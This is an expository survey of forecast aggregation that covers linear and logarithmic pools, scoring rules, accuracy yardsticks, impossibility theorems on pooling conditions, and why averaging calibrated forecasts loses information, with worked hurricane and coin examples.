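# Combining expert forecasts and the proven limits of combination rules

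## The problem, the basic rules and the yardsticks

Forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling, is the task of turning several probabilities for the same event into one. It comes up when a decision rests on more than one source of advice, as in meteorology, economics, epidemiology, national security, and machine learning, where engineers often put one question to several models and combine the outputs. Researchers call the sources *experts*, whether they are people or programs. The *aggregator* is whoever produces the single probability, and a *combination rule* is a function that takes the experts' forecasts and returns one.

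Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give a typical case in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. A hurricane is approaching Miami, and the governor of Florida wants to know the chance of a direct hit before ordering an evacuation. Three weather models, which the governor's meteorologist trusts equally, put it at 10%, 25% and 70%, but the meteorologist must report one figure. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) called the problem ubiquitous and added that "our theoretical understanding of this question is fairly shallow". The existing theorems are exact, but we need to examine which goals for a combination rule they prove impossible outright, and which they prove impossible only under assumptions that real experts may not meet.

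### What the experts know and the aggregator does not

Most of the theory assumes that experts reason perfectly. Before seeing any evidence, they all agree on the probability of the event, called the *prior*. Each expert then sees a piece of private evidence, a *signal*, and revises the prior by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. The revised probability is that expert's forecast. The prior and the joint distribution of the outcome and all the signals make up the *information structure*, which describes how good each expert's evidence is and how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

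Overlap in the experts' information matters even in simple cases. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses a coin that is equally likely to have a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Two experts each watch one flip today and forecast the probability that tomorrow's flip lands heads. An expert who saw heads forecasts 5/9, and one who saw tails forecasts 4/9. The best combined forecast depends on whether they watched separate flips or the same one.

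| Seen by the two experts | Their forecasts | Separate flips: how often | Separate flips: best combination | Same flip: how often | Same flip: best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 5/9, 5/9 | 5/18 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| One of each | 5/9, 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 | never | none |
| Tails and tails | 4/9, 4/9 | 5/18 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/9 |

When both experts report 5/9, the right answer is 3/5 in one situation and 5/9 in the other. An aggregator who sees only the reports cannot tell which situation holds, so any function of the reports gives the wrong answer in at least one of them.

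Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, built a formal model of an aggregator who sees only the forecasts and knows neither the prior nor the signals. They became interested in the problem while planning a weekend, when three weather services put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv that Friday at 60%, 77% and 90%. The aggregator also meets the experts only once, like a patient who has prognoses from several doctors but no record of how their earlier ones turned out.

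Calibration recurs throughout the theory. An expert is *calibrated* if the event happens a fraction p of the times the expert forecasts p, that is, if P(event | forecast = p) = p for every p the expert uses. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, point out that experts who update correctly are calibrated however much or little evidence they have. A forecaster who sees nothing and repeats the prior every day is perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone who already knows the prior. So two calibrated experts can report 10% and 70% for the same hurricane without either having made a mistake. Calibration also does little to determine how experts' forecasts depend on one another, because the possible dependencies grow exponentially with the number of experts while the constraints from calibration grow only linearly.

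### Three simple rules

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

p* = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and express how much the aggregator trusts each expert. With equal weights, the hurricane forecasts give (10 + 25 + 70)/3 = 35%.

The *logarithmic pool* takes the average on a different scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For a yes-or-no event the logarithmic pool is the probability p* whose log-odds are the weighted average of the experts' log-odds:

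ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₘ ln(pₘ/(1 − pₘ))

The hurricane forecasts correspond to odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 7/3. Their product is 7/81, and the cube root of that gives odds of about 0.442, or a probability of about 31%. With more than two outcomes, the aggregator takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The *median* is the middle forecast, here 25%, or the midpoint of the two middle ones when the number of experts is even.

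Log-odds may look like an odd scale to average on, but they are the natural unit of evidence. Written in log-odds, Bayes' rule is an addition: an expert's log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of that expert's evidence. The equally weighted logarithmic pool is therefore the forecast of an imaginary person whose evidence has the average strength of everyone's evidence. (Neyman at once asks why one should average the evidence and not add it.)

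The three rules can give very different results. Suppose the third weather model reports 99% instead of 70%. The median stays at 25%, the linear pool rises from 35% to about 45%, and the logarithmic pool rises from 31% to about 61%, because the step from 70% to 99% is very large in log-odds. Neyman gives another example, in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing and reports 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98%, although together the experts have nearly ruled out the other two. The logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%. This sensitivity to extreme forecasts is also a weakness. A single forecast of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0 whatever the other experts report, unless one of them reports 1, in which case the pool is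 undefined.

### Scoring a forecast

To compare combination rules, we need a way to score the accuracy of forecasts. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The obvious score, the probability she gave to whatever happened, is not proper. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected score rises to 0.70.

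Two proper rules dominate the field. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is x, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice is x = p. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Some authors, including Neyman, sum the squared errors over all outcomes, which doubles the figures for a yes-or-no event. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed it is a penalty, so lower is again better.

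| Rule | Forecast | Brier score, hit | Brier score, miss | Log penalty, hit | Log penalty, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Logarithmic pool | 31% | 0.48 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Median | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

One hurricane cannot show which rule is best, because the lowest forecast scores best if the storm turns away and the highest scores best if it does not. The two scores also differ in how heavily they penalize large errors. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980, which is only slightly better than the 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 between the same two forecasts, and it has no upper limit.

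### Four yardsticks

Some events are harder to predict than others, so a raw score means little without a comparison to what someone else could have achieved. Theorists have used four such comparisons.

The most demanding yardstick is the *omniscient benchmark*, the forecast of someone who knows the information structure and sees every expert's signal. Arieli and colleagues show that under the Brier score, a rule's expected shortfall against this benchmark is the average squared distance between the rule's forecast and the omniscient one. A rule's *worst-case regret* is the largest such shortfall over some class of information structures. Neyman and Roughgarden prefer the *approximation ratio*, the share of the omniscient forecaster's improvement over the prior that the rule captures. A milder benchmark is an aggregator who knows the information structure but sees only the forecasts. Arieli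 and colleagues found that using it did not lower their bounds on what a rule can guarantee.

*A randomly chosen expert* is a much easier benchmark to beat. In the hurricane example, picking one of the three models at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.4875 if the storm hits and 0.1875 if it misses. The linear pool scores 0.4225 and 0.1225, which is better by exactly 0.065 in both cases. The meteorologist can therefore be sure of that gain without knowing how the models work.

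The other two yardsticks need a sequence of forecasts with known outcomes. One is *the best expert in hindsight*, the expert with the best total score. The other is *the best fixed weights in hindsight*, the single set of weights that would have scored best if the aggregator had used it in the pool from the beginning. The best weights can never do worse than the best expert on the same record, because putting all the weight on one expert is an option. *Hindsight regret* is the aggregator's total shortfall against whichever of these two comparisons the theorem uses. The aim is usually for this total to grow more slowly than the number of forecasts, so that the average shortfall approaches zero. Hindsight regret is different from worst-case regret, which concerns the expected loss on one question.

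The four can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A hundred experts forecast many events, each with a 50% chance of happening. For each event, every expert gets an independent clue that points the right way 60% of the time, and so reports a probability of either 60% or 40%.

| Yardstick | Expected Brier score per question |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen expert | 0.24 |
| Best expert in hindsight, over a long run | almost 0.24 |
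| Best fixed weights in a linear pool, over a long run | about 0.23 |
| Omniscient benchmark | about 0.02 |

An aggregator who copies the same expert every time scores reasonably well on the first three measures but very badly on the last, because a hundred clues together nearly always reveal the answer. Arieli and colleagues make the same point more generally for experts with equally good, independent evidence. Copying one of them does as well in expectation as the best expert, however many there are, but in the worst case the gap to the omniscient benchmark stays close to its maximum.

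An aggregator who comes within 0.02 of the omniscient forecaster is also, in expectation, at most 0.02 behind any expert on the panel. But a proof that a rule beats a random expert, or keeps up with the best one, doesn't show how much of the available information the rule discards. Even the guarantee of being at most 0.02 behind every expert can be weak, because an aggregator who meets it can still be worse than all of them.

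### Four kinds of theorem

The oldest kind of result states conditions that any sensible rule should meet and identifies the rules that meet them. For example, if every expert says 30%, the combined forecast should be 30%. When new public evidence arrives, pooling the experts' updated forecasts should also give the same answer as pooling their original forecasts and then updating the result. These *consistency conditions* need no assumptions about where the forecasts came from. Each is attractive alone, but no rule satisfies all the usual ones.

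Other theorists assume an information structure and derive the best rule for it. The simplest assumption is that the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once the outcome is fixed. The best combined odds are then the product of the experts' odds divided by the prior odds raised to the power n − 1, where n is the number of experts. In the hurricane example, the three forecasts combine to about 8% if the prior is 50%, which is lower than any of them, and to about 44% if the prior is 25%. Both answers follow correctly from the same forecasts, but neither is close to the 35%, 31% or 25% that the simple rules give. This sort of theorem works very well for an aggregator who knows the structure, but Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, warn that it can mislead one who is wrong about the dependence between the experts.

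Worst-case results, which the literature calls *robust*, are meant to hold without that knowledge. The theorist chooses a broad class of information structures and looks for the rule with the best worst-case performance across it. If the class contains every possible structure, the aggregator can guarantee nothing worthwhile, so any useful guarantee depends on how the theorist narrows the class. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes that a robust rule's output may be a hedge between several probabilities that correct updating could produce, rather than one of them. Work on robust rules continues, and Chen and colleagues have extended it to cases where the experts have evidence only about conditions that affect the event's probability, as air pressure affects the chance of rain, and the aggregator does not know how likely the event is under each condition.

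The remaining approach is for an aggregator who forecasts repeatedly to shift weight towards the experts who have done well. Theorems bound the hindsight regret of particular methods for doing this. Some of these bounds hold for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, but Neyman and Roughgarden had to assume calibrated experts to get a useful bound for the logarithmic pool with the logarithmic score. These methods don't help with the first forecast, when there is no record yet.

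## Conditions that no combination rule can satisfy together

Statisticians and philosophers have studied consistency conditions, which they usually call axioms, since the 1960s. Most of them become restrictive only when the experts forecast several things at once. Suppose exactly one of a list of *outcomes* will happen, such as heavy rain, light rain or no rain. An *event* is any set of outcomes, so "rain" is the set of the first two. Expert i gives every event A a probability Pᵢ(A), and the rule F combines the experts' complete forecasts P₁, …, Pₙ into one complete forecast P.

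### Four conditions

*Unanimity preservation* has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version requires P to be the experts' shared forecast when they agree about every event. The stronger version requires that if all the experts give an event A the same probability, P(A) equals that probability, even if they disagree about other events.

*Eventwise independence* requires the combined probability of an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Formally, each event A has a function D_A such that P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)). Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give two practical reasons for this requirement: it lets a committee consider one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the committee's probability for snow by adding hail to the agenda.

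*External Bayesianity*, which Madansky proposed in *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), concerns new evidence that all the experts share. Let L(ω) be the probability of seeing this evidence if ω is the true outcome. Bayes' rule turns a forecast P into an updated forecast Pᴸ:

Pᴸ(ω) = P(ω)L(ω) / Σ P(ω′)L(ω′)

where the sum runs over all outcomes ω′. The condition is that

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

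so that updating the experts and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling them and then updating. Under a rule that breaks this condition, someone who controls the release of news can shift the combined forecast by choosing to release it before or after the pooling.

*Independence preservation* requires A and B to be independent under P whenever every expert treats them as statistically independent, so that Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B) for every i.

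An aggregator can meet all four conditions by always copying the same expert, whatever the others report. Such a rule is called *dictatorial*, and the theorems concern which other rules, if any, meet the conditions.

### Pooling one event at a time

Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that with more than two outcomes the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. This is surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow almost any function, and a different one for each event.

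Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, sets out the proof. It uses a close relative of unanimity preservation: an outcome to which every expert gives zero must also get zero in the combined forecast. Suppose the experts give three outcomes the probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y, where each letter stands for a list with one number per expert. Now change the forecasts to 0, x + y and 1 − x − y. The experts' probabilities for the third outcome have not changed, so its combined probability cannot change either. The combined probabilities must add up to 1 both times, which means that the first two outcomes must keep the same total:

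D₁(x) + D₂(y) = D₂(x + y)

Setting y = 0 shows that D₁ and D₂ are the same function, D, which must therefore satisfy D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only such functions with values between 0 and 1 multiply each expert's probability by a fixed weight and add the results.

The argument doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes. The combined probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and many rules satisfy that requirement. For a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool meets all four conditions, provided no expert reports 0 or 1. (Independence preservation is trivial here because there is no second event.) So the theorem doesn't prevent the meteorologist in Miami from meeting all four with a single probability for the hurricane. The conditions conflict when there is a third outcome, or when the aggregator also needs a probability for the evidence itself.

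An aggregator using the linear pool cannot give one expert more weight on wind and another more weight on rain, because the combined probabilities may then fail to add up to 100%. Rounding causes a similar problem. If one expert reports 33%, 33% and 34% for three outcomes and another reports 34%, 34% and 32%, the averages are 33.5%, 33.5% and 33%, which round to a total of 101%. Wagner describes a theorem showing that no rounding method can solve this. If forecasts may take only finitely many values, the rules that combine each outcome separately either copy one expert or always return the same forecast. *Realistic opinion aggregation* reports that only the dictatorial rules, which copy one expert, remain if the rule must also respect unanimous opinions in a minimal way.

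Experts can also manipulate a linear pool. If one expert believes 60% and the other reports 40%, the equally weighted pool is 50%, but the first expert can move it to 60% by claiming 80%. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule non-manipulable if no expert can ever move a combined probability towards his own by misreporting. They proved that any such rule must be eventwise independent, and that if it also preserves unanimity, it must be a linear pool. Every linear pool can be manipulated unless it is dictatorial, so only dictatorial rules meet both conditions. The theorem again does not cover a single yes-or-no question, where an odd number of experts can prevent manipulation by using the median.

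### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose two experts put an event at 20% and 80%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event happens as if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4. With equal weights, the order of pooling and updating changes the result of the linear pool but not that of the logarithmic pool.

| Stage | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
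|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Pool first, then update | | | 80% | 80% |
| Update first, then pool | 50% | 94% | 72% | 80% |

The logarithmic pool passes because the evidence adds ln 4 to each expert's log-odds, and so adds ln 4 to their average. With more than two outcomes, the evidence multiplies every expert's probability for ω by L(ω). The weighted geometric mean then contains L(ω) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L(ω) because the weights sum to 1.

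Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula has this property. The main extra requirement is a weak form of eventwise independence, under which the combined figure for an outcome depends only on the experts' figures for that outcome, apart from the final rescaling. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described a more general class of externally Bayesian rules, including logarithmic pools whose weights vary with the forecasts, as long as shared evidence never changes the weights. Dietrich and List consider the additional conditions that single out the ordinary logarithmic pool to be technical and not compelling in themselves.

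Linear pools fail external Bayesianity unless they are dictatorial, so with more than two outcomes only dictatorial rules satisfy unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together. Whether this failure is a serious defect depends on how one interprets the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe two racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who seem equally expert until they learn that a horse called Sugar won yesterday. Daniel had thought this very likely and Fang very unlikely, so it is natural to trust Daniel more afterwards. Raiffa showed in 1968 that a linear pool can update correctly if each expert's weight changes in this way, in proportion to the probability the expert had given to the evidence. In the example above, the equal weights become 32% and 68%, and 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94% gives the correct 80%.

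A linear pool gives the forecast of someone who thinks that one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. That person should adjust the weights in response to evidence about who is right, and the 72% comes from leaving the weights fixed.

### Independent events

The same reading explains why linear pools do not preserve independence. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 20%, the other gives each 80%, and both treat the events as independent. The first expert puts the chance of both events at 4% and the second puts it at 64%, so an equally weighted linear pool gives 34%. But the pool gives each event 50%, so independence would require 25%. If the first event happens, the pooled probability of the second rises from 50% to 0.34/0.50 = 68%. This is reasonable for someone who takes the first event as a sign that the expert who said 80% is right.

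The logarithmic pool gives each of the four combinations 25% here, which keeps the events independent. It always preserves independence when there are four outcomes or fewer, but it can fail to do so with five. Suppose two experts each give A and B a probability of 50% and treat them as independent, so that each combination gets 25%. The fifth outcome comes from splitting "A and B" into two cases, which one expert puts at 20% and 5% and the other at 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives "A and B" about 21.1%, but its probabilities for A and B multiply to about 22.4%, so the events are no longer independent.

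Many authors doubt that independence is worth preserving in general. With a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded might assign probabilities that also happen to make these events independent, and there seems little reason for the combined forecast to preserve that coincidence. Dietrich and List would preserve independence only where it reflects the causal structure. Elkin and Pettigrew are more concerned about losing independence, because a group that doesn't preserve its members' shared judgments of independence may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

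### Dalkey's theorem and the reply

Norman Dalkey (1972), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*, concluded that there is no consistent way to combine individual probabilities. His theorem assumes that the same function f applies to every event, so that P(A) = f(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)). This is stricter than eventwise independence, which allows a different function for each event. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, f must be a weighted average. But the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so if f also applies to conditional probabilities, it must preserve products. The 34% and 25% above show that an average does not, and only a dictatorial rule meets both requirements.

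Bordley and Wolff (1981) replied in *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, a note in *Management Science*. They named Dalkey's premise the *context-free assumption*, argued that it is unreasonable, and presented several known methods that don't need it. The hurricane example supports their argument because the right way to combine the same three forecasts depended on the prior. Combining forecasts well therefore requires some knowledge of the event as well as the numbers.

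Dalkey had also objected to deriving the combined forecast by Bayes' rule, arguing that this would require all the experts except at most one to give forecasts unrelated to the event. Bordley and Wolff traced this requirement to his assuming both that the experts' forecasts are independent once the outcome is fixed and that they are independent overall. Informative experts cannot satisfy both assumptions. If two outcomes are equally likely, and two experts each have a clue that points the right way 60% of the time, independently once the outcome is fixed, the clues agree 52% of the time because both depend on the outcome. Overall independence would require them to agree 50% of the time. Dalkey's objection no longer holds without the assumption of overall independence.

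### Overruling a unanimous group

Later theorems reach an impossibility without the context-free assumption, which is easy to give up. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, restrict external Bayesianity to evidence that simply rules out some outcomes, and show that only dictatorial rules satisfy both this weaker condition and eventwise independence. They need not assume unanimity separately. If every expert gives A probability zero, learning that A is false changes nobody's forecast, so it cannot change the combined forecast, which must already give A probability zero. By Aczél and Wagner's theorem, only linear pools then remain, and the updating condition rules out all of those except the dictatorial ones.

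In their example of what can go wrong, a company board bets according to its average opinion. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Every member thinks the two outcomes are independent, so each puts the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 5/9. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one succeeds. The board accepts because the expected payout is about $20,560.

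A year later the anvil factory fails. The board's average probability for balloons is still 1/2, so it also accepts an $18,000 bet that pays $37,000 if balloons fail. It has now spent $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails. If anvils had succeeded, the broker could have achieved the same result by offering a bet on balloons succeeding.

The board avoids this loss if it uses the logarithmic pool. The pool assigns each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, which puts the chance of exactly one success at 1/2, so the board declines the first bet even though every member wanted it. The logarithmic pool meets the weaker version of unanimity preservation but breaks the stronger one. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can update consistently, meet the stronger version, treat all experts alike and treat all outcomes alike.

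The proof needs only two experts and three outcomes:

| Forecast | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Expert 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Combined forecast | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Suppose two experts assign three outcomes the probabilities (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). Unanimity requires the combined forecast to give outcome 3 a probability of 2/7, and symmetry requires it to split the rest equally between outcomes 1 and 2, with 5/14 each. Now suppose everyone learns that outcome 1 did not happen. Updating the combined forecast gives outcomes 2 and 3 probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9. But if the experts update first, their forecasts become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and symmetry requires the combined forecast to be 1/2 and 1/2 instead. For two experts, Russell and colleagues derive a contradiction even without assuming that the rule treats all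 outcomes alike.

A rule that updates consistently, treats all outcomes alike and never jumps when forecasts change slightly must be a weighted geometric mean of the forecasts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Treating the experts alike makes the weights equal, and the weaker version of unanimity makes the weights add up to 1, which leaves only the equally weighted logarithmic pool. This is a better argument for that pool than the technical conditions in the earlier literature, but it requires giving up the stronger version of unanimity.

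An aggregator can avoid the conflict by reporting the set of all the experts' forecasts instead of a single forecast. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this approach meets suitably extended versions of every condition. It may suit a summary of scientific opinion, but someone who must report one probability still has to choose which conditions to give up.

### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List think the choice should depend on what the group wants and what its members know. A linear pool may be a fair compromise between members' opinions, but they find no good justification for it as a way of using evidence. They also question eventwise independence for events that are artificial combinations. The group's probability for "snow or wind", for example, should be allowed to depend on what its members think about snow and about wind separately. In related work, they therefore propose pooling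 opinions on basic events, the *premises*, and letting the results constrain the probabilities of other events.

Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for a group that has discussed all its evidence and disagrees only about how to interpret it. External Bayesianity makes sense there because everyone sees any new evidence. They argue that both external Bayesianity and unanimity lose their appeal when each expert has separate private evidence. If several experts start from a much lower prior and each reach 90% on separate evidence, the combined forecast should be above 90%. Even equally informed colleagues may support each other in this way. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure, which seems a reason to become more confident.

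For private evidence Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with *individualwise Bayesianity*. If one expert receives evidence, updating that expert before pooling should give the same result as updating the combined forecast afterwards. They prove that the only rules with this property are the *multiplicative pools*:

P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω)

Here P₀ is a fixed distribution and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If P₀ is proportional to the experts' shared prior raised to the power 1 − n, the result is the rule already described for conditionally independent signals, which counts the prior once instead of n times.

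A multiplicative pool goes wrong when the evidence is shared. With a 50% prior, the experts at 20% and 80% combine to 50%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should take this to 80%. If both experts update on it first, the multiplicative pool gives 94%, because it counts the evidence twice. (Elkin and Pettigrew do credit multiplicative pools with external Bayesianity, but their version covers only evidence that rules outcomes out. Its likelihoods are 0 or 1, and multiplying these by themselves changes nothing.)

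Choosing between the two rules therefore requires judging how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and most real panels fall between the two extremes.

### Consistency and accuracy

The four conditions restrict how a rule's forecasts fit together, not how well they match actual outcomes. A rule can therefore meet all four and still forecast badly, for example by always copying the worst forecaster on the panel.

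Elkin and Pettigrew treat accuracy as a separate question, and one of their results favours the linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. Under a wide class of proper scoring rules, whenever a combined forecast is not such an average, there is another forecast that every expert expects to be more accurate. For example, suppose two forecasters both give no rain 50%, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives no rain about 51.5%, but both forecasters expect 50% to score better. However, each expert judges accuracy by their own beliefs, which leave out whatever the other experts know. Finding out how well a rule will really score requires assumptions about the experts' evidence or a comparison of their forecasts with outcomes.

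## Why an average of good forecasts wastes information

Averaging loses accuracy even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ is uncalibrated and too close to the prior. The problem arises with just two experts. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and each expert has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, with the two clues independent given the outcome. Each expert then reports either 70% or 30%, and both are calibrated.

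| Forecasts | How often | Linear pool | How often the event then happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 29% | 70% | 84% |
| One of each | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% and 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% |

When the average forecast is 70%, the event happens 84% of the time. An expert who reports 70% is allowing for everything she doesn't know. A second clue pointing the same way removes some of that uncertainty, but the average still allows for all of it.

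### The variance argument

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let X be a calibrated forecast, meaning that Y averages x across the cases where the forecast is x. Then Cov(X, Y) = Var(X).

Now take the average of two calibrated forecasts, M = (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its covariance with the outcome is the average of the two covariances, and therefore of the two variances:

Cov(M, Y) = ½Var(X₁) + ½Var(X₂)

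But its own variance is smaller:

Var(M) = ½Var(X₁) + ½Var(X₂) − ¼E[(X₁ − X₂)²]

The last term is zero only if the experts always agree. Otherwise Var(M) is less than Cov(M, Y), so M cannot be calibrated. The argument works for any number of experts and any fixed weights, as long as at least two experts with positive weight sometimes disagree.

In the example, the variance is 0.04 for each expert's forecasts and 0.0232 for the pool's. The line that best predicts the outcome from the pool has a slope of 0.04/0.0232, or about 1.72, so when the pool moves 20 points from the prior, the chance of the event moves about 34 points.

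The average's expected Brier score is also lower than that of a randomly chosen expert by ¼E[(X₁ − X₂)²], which here is 0.21 − 0.193 = 0.017. Disagreement therefore makes averaging better than picking one expert at random, but it also makes the average underconfident.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The aggregator fits the distribution's two parameters to past forecasts and outcomes. If both parameters equal 2, the function is 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 50% unchanged and raises 70% to about 78%. This is a form of *extremizing*, which means moving a combined forecast further from the prior, or from 50% if the aggregator doesn't know the prior.

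Recalibrating an average forecast cannot recover everything that averaging discards. Forecasts of 90% and 30% average to 60%, and so do two forecasts of 60%. With a 50% prior and conditionally independent signals, the correct combined forecasts are 79% and 69% respectively, but recalibration adjusts only the average, so it gives the same result for both pairs.

### Rules that stay between the forecasts

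The variance argument doesn't cover the median, which has no fixed weights, or the logarithmic pool, which averages on another scale. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extended the result to nearly every kind of average. He sets a weak requirement, calling a rule *efficient* if, under at least one information structure, it always gives the correct probability given all the forecasts.

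His theorem covers rules that return the experts' forecast when they all agree and otherwise give a value strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts. Linear and logarithmic pools with positive weights do this, as do trimmed means and, apart from some contrived cases, the median. No such rule is efficient if the experts are calibrated, at least two of them sometimes disagree, and each expert's evidence can take only finitely many forms.

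The proof starts with the situations in which the correct combined probability is lowest, say 10%. Each expert's forecast is an average of the correct combined probabilities over all the situations that the expert cannot tell apart, so no forecast can be below 10%. If the experts disagree in one of these situations, a rule that lands strictly above the lowest forecast gives more than 10%, which is wrong. If they agree, the rule repeats their forecast, which must be 10% for the rule to be correct. Since no situation has a correct probability below 10%, a forecast of 10% means that every situation the expert cannot tell apart from this one also has a correct probability of 10%. We can therefore set these situations aside and repeat the argument for the next-lowest value. Repeating it for every value shows that the rule can always be correct only if the experts never disagree.

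The word "strictly" is needed because a rule can be efficient without ever leaving the range of the forecasts. Suppose two experts forecast whether a fair die will land on an even number. One learns only whether it landed on 1, and the other only whether it landed on 6. If it lands on 1, they report 0% and 40%, and the correct forecast given what both know is 0%, the lower of the two. If it lands on any number from 2 to 5, they report 60% and 40%, and the correct forecast is 50%, their exact average.

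The theorem also depends on the experts having finite evidence. Satopää constructs a case in which the experts divide the range from 0 to 1 into infinitely many intervals, finer towards the ends, and the correct combination always falls strictly between the two forecasts. He dismisses this case as physically impossible because real experts have finite information. But if the division stops after a very large number of intervals, the combination fails only in tiny intervals at the two ends. The theorem therefore shows that some loss is unavoidable, but not that it is large.

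How much information an average loses depends on why the experts differ. Satopää shows that averaging gives too little weight to private evidence. Suppose two economists forecast growth. Both see a shared piece of evidence that shifts the best forecast by S, and each sees a private piece that shifts it by P₁ or P₂. If the three pieces are independent and their effects add up, the economists' forecasts differ from the prior by S + P₁ and S + P₂. Someone with all the evidence would move by S + P₁ + P₂, but the average moves by only S + ½P₁ + ½P₂, because it counts the shared evidence once and each private piece at half its weight.

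The aggregator sees only the two forecasts and cannot separate the shared evidence from the private evidence. If the shared piece and the two private pieces matter equally, the best weight on each economist's departure from the prior is 2/3. This counts the shared evidence 4/3 times and each private piece 2/3 times, and its mean squared distance from the full-information forecast is a third smaller than the simple average's. Overcounting the shared evidence is worthwhile because it allows more weight on the private evidence.

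Averages work very well when everyone has the same evidence. In 1906, 787 people at a fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound too low. They had all looked at the same animal, so their guesses differed mainly because of error, and averaging cancels errors.

### Two forecasts of 70%

Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, derived from axioms the rule already described for conditionally independent signals. It also follows directly from Bayes' rule. Let o₀ be the prior odds and oᵢ the odds that expert i reports. An aggregator who knows the prior can recover the likelihood ratio of expert i's signal as oᵢ/o₀, and for conditionally independent signals these ratios multiply:

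o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀) = (o₁ × … × oₙ)/o₀ⁿ⁻¹

In log-odds, the aggregator starts from the prior and adds each expert's difference from it. With n experts, the result is n times as far from the prior as the equally weighted logarithmic pool.

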